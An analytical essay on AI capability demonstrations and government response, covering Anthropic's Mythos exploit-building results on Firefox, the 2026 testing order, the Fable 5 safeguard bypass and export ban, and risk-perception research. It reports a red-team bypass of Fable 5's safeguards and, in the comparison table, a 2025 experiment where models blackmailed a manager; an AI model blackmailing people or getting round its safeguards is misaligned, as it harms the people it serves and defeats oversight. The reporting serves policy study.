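Most of Anthropic's own evidence on building attacks came from a test on Firefox. The researchers gave each model crashes from 50 categories that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the browser, and asked it to turn one into an attack that could run any code. They made five attempts per category, 250 in all. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos produced a working exploit 181 times. Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

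Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs, which the model picked out regardless of where it started. When Anthropic removed those two bugs and repeated the test, the results changed a great deal. The system card shows the new results only in charts, but a web page called *Firefox 147* gives the numbers.

| Model | Full success, all bugs | Full success, two bugs removed | At least partial success, all bugs | At least partial success, two bugs removed |
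|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0 | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0 | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

Without the two easiest bugs, Mythos fully succeeded in about 11 of 250 attempts. It still gained some control over the program in most attempts, but rarely completed the attack. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and other defences that a real attacker would have to get past. The 72 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos could break into a Firefox user's computer.

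It is better evidence that Mythos had improved on earlier models, because Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available and almost never exploited them. A real attacker also needs only one good bug, so the ability to pick the most promising one from a pile of crashes is dangerous in itself. The lower figure mainly shows that success depends heavily on which flaws are available, and that quoting only one of the two percentages misleads people.

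Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from about 15 benchmarks, most of which test how well models build exploits. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they relied on tests of an early version of Mythos, or on tests so easy that both models got nearly full marks.

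### Fixes in real software

Epoch was less sure that Mythos was a large advance in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. A fair comparison would give each model the same budget and code.

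The results also varied by project. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Firefox's developers fixed all 271 bugs before release. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the AI tools he already used. Curl was a hard test because it is one of the most heavily audited programs, and a browser has far more code to search for flaws.

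False alarms had been a serious burden on maintainers of free software. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that only months earlier, AI-written bug reports were mostly "unwanted slop" that took seconds to produce and a long time to disprove. Mythos's skill at building exploits made it dangerous, but also more useful to defenders. Epoch thinks this skill is partly why Mythos raises fewer false alarms, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

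Withholding the model was a sensible precaution given what Anthropic knew in April. The model's improvement at building attacks was real, one browser alone had hundreds of undiscovered flaws, and the company could relax the restriction later, which it did in stages. On 6 October it opened its most capable models, including the newer Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access. The April announcement was also excellent publicity, which is a good reason to want tests by people with no commercial interest in the results.

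### From the March framework to the June order

On 20 March, less than three weeks before the Mythos announcement, the White House published a plan for national AI legislation. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) called it a return to the administration's "pro-AI" position, only weeks after the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Most coverage described the plan as deregulation that would also stop states from making their own rules. NYU Stern's *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) argued that this was incomplete, because five of the plan's seven parts called for new federal action, for example on child safety and fraud.

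Mythos shifted the policy discussion to national security. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve met bank chiefs after the announcement, and the White House began to consider reviewing powerful models before their release. eWeek's *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* reported that concern had escalated after Anthropic developed the model, and that a review might not give the government power to stop a launch.

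By May officials had drafted an executive order that would give the government 90 days of access to a new model. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the 90 days of testing mandatory, while Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions only the length of the window. On 21 May Trump postponed the signing ceremony. O'Brien's (2026) *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* reports that he worried the policy could weaken America's technological lead.

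Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, without a ceremony. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing.

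The order also gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It required them to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including access to the covered models where appropriate. A separate security memorandum followed on 5 June.

The order never mentions Mythos, but its contents suggest how much the demonstration mattered. The test for whether a model is covered concerns only hacking and leaves out biological weapons. The 2009 House bill that followed the Aurora test was similarly narrow. Mythos gave officials good reason to review hacking ability, but not to treat it as the only ability worth reviewing.

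"Reversal" is also a slightly strong word, because Anthropic had agreed to federal testing long before Mythos. The main changes were that the White House now wanted routine access to models before release and put the NSA in charge of deciding which ones to cover.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. An official told Axios for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that they finished on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August companies reviewed the scheme at the White House, and those present agreed to it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the scheme covered, where the thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early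 access.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, based on leaked details, that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't easily withdraw an open model after release, so checking it beforehand matters more than checking a closed model with the same abilities. But the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and many came from Chinese companies, over which a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence.

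The White House had still not published its testing framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The government has a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to look less capable. That doesn't explain hiding the rules on who is covered and what a developer has to do. As with the restricted details of Aurora, the secrecy mainly affects people trying to comply.

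Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system on 26 June. By then the government had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market with an export ban, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. From the other side of politics, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The order calls the framework voluntary, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its product may not feel free to refuse. If so, the public has the disadvantages of a licensing system without published criteria that anyone could challenge.

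### The attacks of autumn 2026

In April, Anthropic had warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread. It expected defenders to benefit most in the long run, but thought the transition might be "tumultuous".

Attacks did increase. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate had risen about eightfold, though it isn't clear how many of the breaches involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted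 critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

But the British centre also said that these were known kinds of attack, made faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. This is quite different from the picture in April of a uniquely skilled model finding flaws that had survived decades of expert review.

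The closest thing to that picture was a scare over PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. In October, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it, and word leaked before the fixes were ready. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but no large-scale attacks had been reported.

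The record so far supports the warning that attacks would become more frequent better than the warning that damage could be severe. It doesn't show whether Anthropic was too alarmed, because the company and its partners spent those months fixing flaws that attackers might otherwise have used. GPT-5.5 was widely released without a disaster, but that doesn't prove much either, because it was considerably worse than Mythos at building exploits.

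The order's review of the newest closed models was a poor match for the autumn attacks. It can delay more dangerous abilities, which may well be worth 30 days, but it doesn't cover the open models that the British centre described, and it can do little about stolen or resold access to models already on the market. The order's lesser-known provisions, on distributing patches and getting security tools to hospitals, banks and utilities that can't afford experts, were better suited to those attacks.

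## The Fable 5 shutdown: one demonstrated bypass and an export ban

Trump's administration forced two new AI models off the market ten days after his June order made government testing of such models voluntary.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer so that the partners could use it for defensive security work. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government hadn't objected.

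That week, Amazon researchers found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested he tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

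Shortly after 5 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring any foreign national, anywhere in the world, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everybody. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

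### Two accounts of the same Friday

The administration's account comes mainly from unnamed officials and from a post by David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes the post. Anthropic gave its own account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and through sources who spoke to reporters.

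| | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials spent hours asking the company to cooperate | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to remove the models, with no details of the threat |
| Seriousness | The bypass let people operate a cyber weapon | The bypass exposed a few minor, known flaws that rival models could also find |
| Response | The chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | A narrow bypass didn't justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users |

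These accounts are partly compatible. Nobody could have repaired the safeguards in 90 minutes, so it seems unfair to say Amodei refused to fix them. But Anthropic could have suspended Fable 5 that afternoon, as it did a few hours later. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of Politico's reporting, reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but didn't commit to withdrawing the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

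Some officials also had worries beyond the bypass. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said that officials never raised it in their conversations about the bypass.

The Washington Post reported a separate dispute over Project Glasswing. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The newspaper also reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's finding gave officials an occasion to do what part of the government already wanted, and the demonstration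 was less responsible for the ban.

### What each party stood to gain

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the latest quarter. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic, as CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out. The shutdown threatened a valuable investment and removed a rival product, but there is no good evidence that either consideration motivated Jassy. Amazon also had an ordinary reason to test Fable 5, because it offered Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the story that Jassy raised the issue in passing. Amazon has declined to discuss the matter.

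Anthropic was preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, so it had a strong interest in calling the bypass minor. It also chose the outside expert who reviewed Amazon's report, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security. She has advised the government on cybersecurity and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the ban, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the ban as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of his department. The Washington Post also has a conflict of interest in its reporting, as Gizmodo noted, because its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman.

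### How a chatbot became an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The ban applied to Anthropic's own staff because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt, but an engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa is not. Rozenshtein warned that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

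It is doubtful that using Fable 5 counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which Anthropic has often warned about. But the department's regulations don't count potential access to a technology as a release. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

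The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered the legal basis plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

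IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues in an analysis that foreigners were probably not the real target, and that officials used export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available. This is plausible, since officials had demanded only hours earlier that Anthropic take the models down completely.

### What the bypass showed

The bypass was real, in that Fable 5 did something it had refused to do when asked directly. Anthropic accepts this but disputes its importance. It deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, to leave a margin for error. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Amazon's technique got into this margin but did not reach the dangerous material beyond it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris goes further and denies that it was a bypass, because defenders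 need this kind of help every day. That is a good argument for not blocking such requests, but the safeguard still failed because people could get around it.

The output Amazon obtained seems to have added very little to what other models offered. The researchers had used published code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 all identified the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

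The comparison is limited because Anthropic ran it itself and, more fundamentally, because a test easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to pass can't show what a much stronger model would do with a hard problem. Mythos Preview had stood out in April for its skill at building difficult attacks, and the public descriptions of Amazon's report don't suggest that the researchers tested this skill.

The best argument for the government is that a minor bypass of Fable 5 mattered more than the same bypass of GPT-5.5, because it might lead to more dangerous skills. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. This argument is a good reason to find out quickly whether the bypass could reach Fable 5's most dangerous skills. Anthropic says it didn't reach them, and the government has published no test showing otherwise.

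How widely the technique worked is also disputed. Anthropic distinguishes narrow bypasses, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. Testers, including the US and British governments, spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal bypass, and Anthropic knew of none by 30 June. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. That would justify much of the government's alarm, but Moussouris's description of Amazon's report doesn't support the claim. The other companies' findings are not public, and neither is the number of attempts the bypass took.

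### The smaller remedies

Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Until the classifier was ready, the company could have suspended Fable 5 alone, or perhaps sent every security-related request to an older model.

None of this required a ban on Mythos 5. Anthropic had given that model fewer safeguards and restricted it to selected partners, so officials learned nothing new about it from the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. If officials distrusted some partners, they could have asked Anthropic to remove them. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company after such a request a few weeks earlier.

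Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls this standard unattainable in practice, and Anthropic had said much the same when it released Fable 5. A government that insisted on that standard would have to ban every capable model.

### What changed before access returned

The new classifier was the main technical change, and it interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the ban.

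Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses. Under the draft, severity depends on how far a bypass takes someone beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on at least the first two.

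The government explained very little. Lutnick wrote on X that his officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). In his letter of 26 June, he mentioned "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the restrictions again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

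Four House members, two from each party, had sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo posted them as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what tests the decision was based on, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the controls.

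Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that assessing models was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and he said the law didn't require them to. Since the letter went out about a day after Jassy's call, any evaluation of the bypass must have been quick, though officials could have begun assessing the model itself much earlier. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had checked Amazon's findings. The NSA's check, CAISI's assessment and Amazon's report are not public.

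### Defenders and allies

By June, Project Glasswing had grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Defense One (2026) relayed a report that the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their access came through the project. The cut-off also surprised the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, close intelligence allies of the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

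Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals in his country had been piloting the model. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". The shutdown gave a vivid example to European leaders, who had long wanted to rely less on American technology. The European Commission had proposed measures to reduce that reliance earlier in June.

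Nearly 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes their view that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that the government hadn't restricted OpenAI's Daybreak, which has similar abilities. Moussouris, who also signed the letter, acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is weak evidence about what the bypass could do.

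The letter's two main arguments are also in tension. If other models were about as good, defenders could switch to them and the ban did limited harm. The ban could have hurt defenders badly only if Anthropic's models offered something the others didn't. The Glasswing partners probably lost the most, since they had the less restricted model. Fable 5 already refused so much routine security work that specialists had joked about it on the day of its release. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unfixed during the shutdown.

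### Did Anthropic invite this?

Yann LeCun, a former head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls but criticised the government for politicising AI. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes both. Sacks also complained that the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyber weapon and then dismissed a way around its safeguards.

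Anthropic had spent two months telling officials that the abilities behind those safeguards were dangerous, so it is not surprising that officials treated the bypass as access to those abilities. Other stories made the model sound even more alarming. Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June that the head of the NSA had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. People later spread this online as a claim that the model had hacked the NSA. Tom's Hardware reported a clarification that the break-in was an authorised internal test in which the red team combined Mythos with other tools.

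But the British government's tests had shown that the warnings about Mythos had some basis, and keeping quiet about its abilities would have been worse. Anthropic also had not asked for this kind of intervention. In an essay published two days before the ban, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing had found unacceptably risky, with protections against arbitrary decisions. A private letter sent a day after a competitor's tip, before the June order's testing process had begun, included none of those protections.

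### Was the ban proportionate?

A short suspension of Fable 5 would have been reasonable. The possible harm was large, officials couldn't just take the company's word, and a few days would have been enough to try the same tasks on weaker models. Anthropic should probably have offered a short suspension on Friday afternoon, when it knew the government was alarmed.

The government instead shut down a second model that the bypass didn't concern and kept the first one offline for 18 days, which on the public record was an overreaction. Officials could have checked the most important fact for themselves before sending the letter, which was that other models could do the same thing. Anthropic told them this that day, and by evening it had confirmed it for GPT-5.5.

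Secret evidence might still change this verdict, such as proof that a Chinese group had used the model or that one of the other five companies had found a much broader bypass. But the government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic blocked one technique and promised closer cooperation. That would be a surprisingly mild remedy if officials had known of anything much worse.

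## What demonstrations changed and distorted across the eight cases

In all eight cases, part of what alarmed the audience came from something nobody had tested.

| Case | Demonstrated | Assumed | Presenter and interest | First response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | NSA hackers entered defence networks with public tools | They could also black out cities and coerce the country | Joint Chiefs and NSA, which stood to gain a larger role | A small task force, after real intrusions in 1998 | US Cyber Command, its distant successor |
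| Dark Winter, 2001 | Leaders ran out of vaccine and didn't know their options | A successful attack, with ten infections per patient | Biodefence researchers, whose field gained from attention | More vaccine, then a plan to vaccinate millions in advance | Enough vaccine for everyone, but fewer than 40,000 vaccinated civilians |
| Aurora, 2007 | Remote commands wrecked a diesel generator | Attackers could get in and hit many machines at once | DHS, which wanted utilities to act | Advice that most utilities could ignore | A working alert system, but few protective devices |
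| Cyber exercises, 2006–2012 | Officials struggled to share information and weren't sure of their powers | The attacks would succeed | DHS, security companies, and a White House seeking votes | Internal tasks at DHS and a failed Senate bill | Revised procedures |
| AI and biological weapons, from 2022 | AI models proposed toxic molecules and plausible recipes | Beginners could carry them out | Companies, academics and campaigners working on the risk | Reporting and DNA-screening rules in 2023 | A revoked order, and better trials |
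| Blackmail experiment, 2025 | Models blackmailed a manager in a scene built to provoke it | Real offices would produce similar scenes | Anthropic, which wanted policymakers to take the risk seriously | Questions in Congress | New training methods at Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A model found and exploited flaws in major software | Attackers would soon have the same skill, and defences would fail | Anthropic, which also gained publicity | An executive order on testing | A voluntary scheme with unpublished rules |
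| Fable 5, 2026 | Researchers got past some safeguards | The bypass opened up the model's most dangerous skills | Amazon, an investor and a competitor | An export ban that took two models offline | A stricter filter and closer cooperation with the government |

Every presenter had something to gain, so we can't use self-interest to tell sound warnings from inflated ones. The NSA was right about the military's networks, and Anthropic was right that Mythos had become much better at building attacks.

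The first response often did not last. The changes that survived were mostly those one organisation could make alone, such as buying vaccine, setting up a unit, keeping a contact list or retraining a model.

### Vividness or readiness

More vivid demonstrations did not always lead to stronger government responses. Aurora, one of the most vivid of the eight cases, put a smoking generator on national television, but most utilities received only advice. There was no film of the Fable 5 bypass, yet the Commerce Department acted about a day after a chief executive mentioned it on a phone call.

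As with the cyber exercises, the main difference was whether officials had the authority to act. The commerce secretary could impose controls by letter, whereas no regulator could order most utilities to protect their generators.

Authority wasn't enough, though. After Eligible Receiver, the Pentagon set up its task force only once real intrusions had made the problem urgent. In the smallpox case, an agency could buy vaccine and a contract was already in place when the anthrax letters arrived. The smallpox stockpile is also one of the most durable results in the table.

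A ready remedy without authority achieved little, as supporters of the 2012 Senate bill found.

Confirming events also matter less than the older cases suggest, since the responses to Mythos and Fable 5 came before any attack resembling the demonstration. It's too early to know whether those responses will last as long as the stockpile.

A prepared institution can also act quickly but badly. The department had the export letter ready because it had used such letters to control chips, but the letter was poorly suited to a chatbot. Readiness therefore explains the speed of a response better than its quality. Eight cases aren't enough to separate these factors properly, because the factors often occurred together and almost any remedy looks "ready" once a government has adopted it.

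Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, found something similar for real disasters in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. He studied "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and which officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Earthquakes led to more debate in Congress about prevention than hurricanes did. Birkland's explanation was that an organised community of scientists and engineers had proposals to offer on earthquakes, and no comparable community existed for hurricanes.

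By his definition, most capability demonstrations are weak focusing events. They do little or no harm, and officials often see them long before the public does (about six months before, in Aurora's case). The delay can give engineers time for repairs, but it also removes the public pressure that might make companies carry them out.

### How one scene changes people's judgement

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask". In a related study, paying people for correct answers made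 no difference.

This shortcut usually works because common things are generally easier to remember. A demonstration weakens that connection. The Aurora film, for example, gave television viewers a clear memory of a kind of attack that nobody is known to have carried out.

People can also underestimate dangers that grow by multiplying. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median answer was 2,250, and the correct one is 40,320. People apparently multiply the first few numbers and then guess too low. An official who hears of 20 smallpox cases could easily make the same mistake, so showing the players in Dark Winter how an epidemic compounds was useful. But the growth rate on the chart was probably much too high.

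Strong emotion causes a different error. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argued that when a risk frightens people, they concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and tend to ignore how unlikely it is. In one experiment, people who heard a vivid description of a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water would pay the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times as high.

This makes it hard to win support for partial remedies. A measure that cuts a risk from 2 percent to 1 percent may be well worth adopting, but the frightening outcome is still possible and feels much the same. Sunstein begins his essay with a remark that worried people aren't reassured by low odds of harm, only by proof that harm is impossible. The officials who reportedly wanted AI safeguards that nobody could ever bypass were asking for that kind of proof.

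Alarm can also spread from person to person. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe two ways this happens. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. In a reputational cascade, people go along with a belief to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. The two usually reinforce each other, often after a striking event, and every repetition makes the belief easier to recall and so more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start this process "availability entrepreneurs", and say their motives can be selfish, altruistic or both.

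Experts can be fooled too. In 1996 an FBI magazine sent to 55,000 law enforcement professionals described a computer virus called "Clinton", which erased itself when it couldn't decide what to infect. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the virus was a joke from a computer magazine's April Fool's column that two academics had taken seriously. The estimate of 250,000 attacks on the Pentagon spread in much the same way, as officials repeated each other's figure and dropped its caveats.

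A clear reputational cascade is harder to find in the eight cases. Some people suspected the White House of pressing the CDC's advisers to raise their vaccination target to 500,000, but the advisers also had practical reasons for the change.

Kuran and Sunstein wrote mainly about public pressure. They proposed protecting civil servants from it, requiring more peer review, and creating a public database of risks. These measures would probably have helped with the 250,000 figure, but they would have done little about the Fable 5 ban, which a few senior officials imposed before most of the public had heard of the bypass.

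People also judge risks by their values. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) criticises Sunstein for treating public fears mostly as mistakes, and argues that disputes about risk are often disputes about how people should live. The 2012 Senate simulation fits this view better than Sunstein's. Senators saw the same simulated blackout and still disagreed about federal regulation, and there is no sign that this was because some had misjudged the odds.

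### The evidence on vivid messages

The belief that vivid messages persuade people better than dull ones has surprisingly weak support. The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the effect "weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) later pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found a small to medium effect. Vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. With an effect of 0.31 on attitudes, a random person who saw the vivid version will be more persuaded than a random person who saw the dull one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if vividness made no difference.

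The true effect may be smaller. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported no significant effect but didn't give the figures. When an experiment had several versions of a message, they compared only the most and least vivid. Many participants were students judging products or health advice, so the result is only a rough guide to how a senator reacts to a classified briefing.

In two experiments, vividness led people to rate a message as more persuasive but didn't change their own attitudes. The organisers of a demonstration could likewise overestimate how much it persuades their audience. The 2012 simulation, for example, mainly impressed senators who already supported the bill.

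Vividness can also make a message less persuasive. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* reports experiments in which the effect of vividness depended on whether the information people had in mind favoured the message. This may explain why one viewer of Cyber ShockWave was more frightened of the officials than of the hackers.

There is less research on cyber attacks. Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011) criticised the use of imagined catastrophes to win support for cyber security. It opens with a quotation about war games in which chaos breaks out in American streets. The quotation ends, "These are all real scenarios." Lawson worried that such stories encourage military control at the expense of repair and resilience, though in a later version he accepted that they had helped put cyber security on the agenda.

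Lawson and his colleagues then studied reactions to *American Blackout*, a 2013 television film about ten days without electricity after a cyber attack. They collected 16,501 tweets that used the film's hashtag on the night of the broadcast and over the following 12 hours. Two people classified a random tenth of them. About 36 percent of the sampled tweets treated such an attack as something that could happen to the writer, and 26 percent treated it as severe. Fewer than 1 percent addressed whether the writer could cope, and none mentioned anything an individual could do to prevent an attack.

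About 16 percent of the tweets were fatalistic or expressed a wish not to think about the subject. In around three quarters of these, the writer treated the attack as something that could happen to them, compared with 29 percent of the others. Lawson and his colleagues concluded that frightening people without offering an effective response can be counterproductive. The film had suggested little that viewers could do except stockpile food and weapons, and even the family that did this barely survived.

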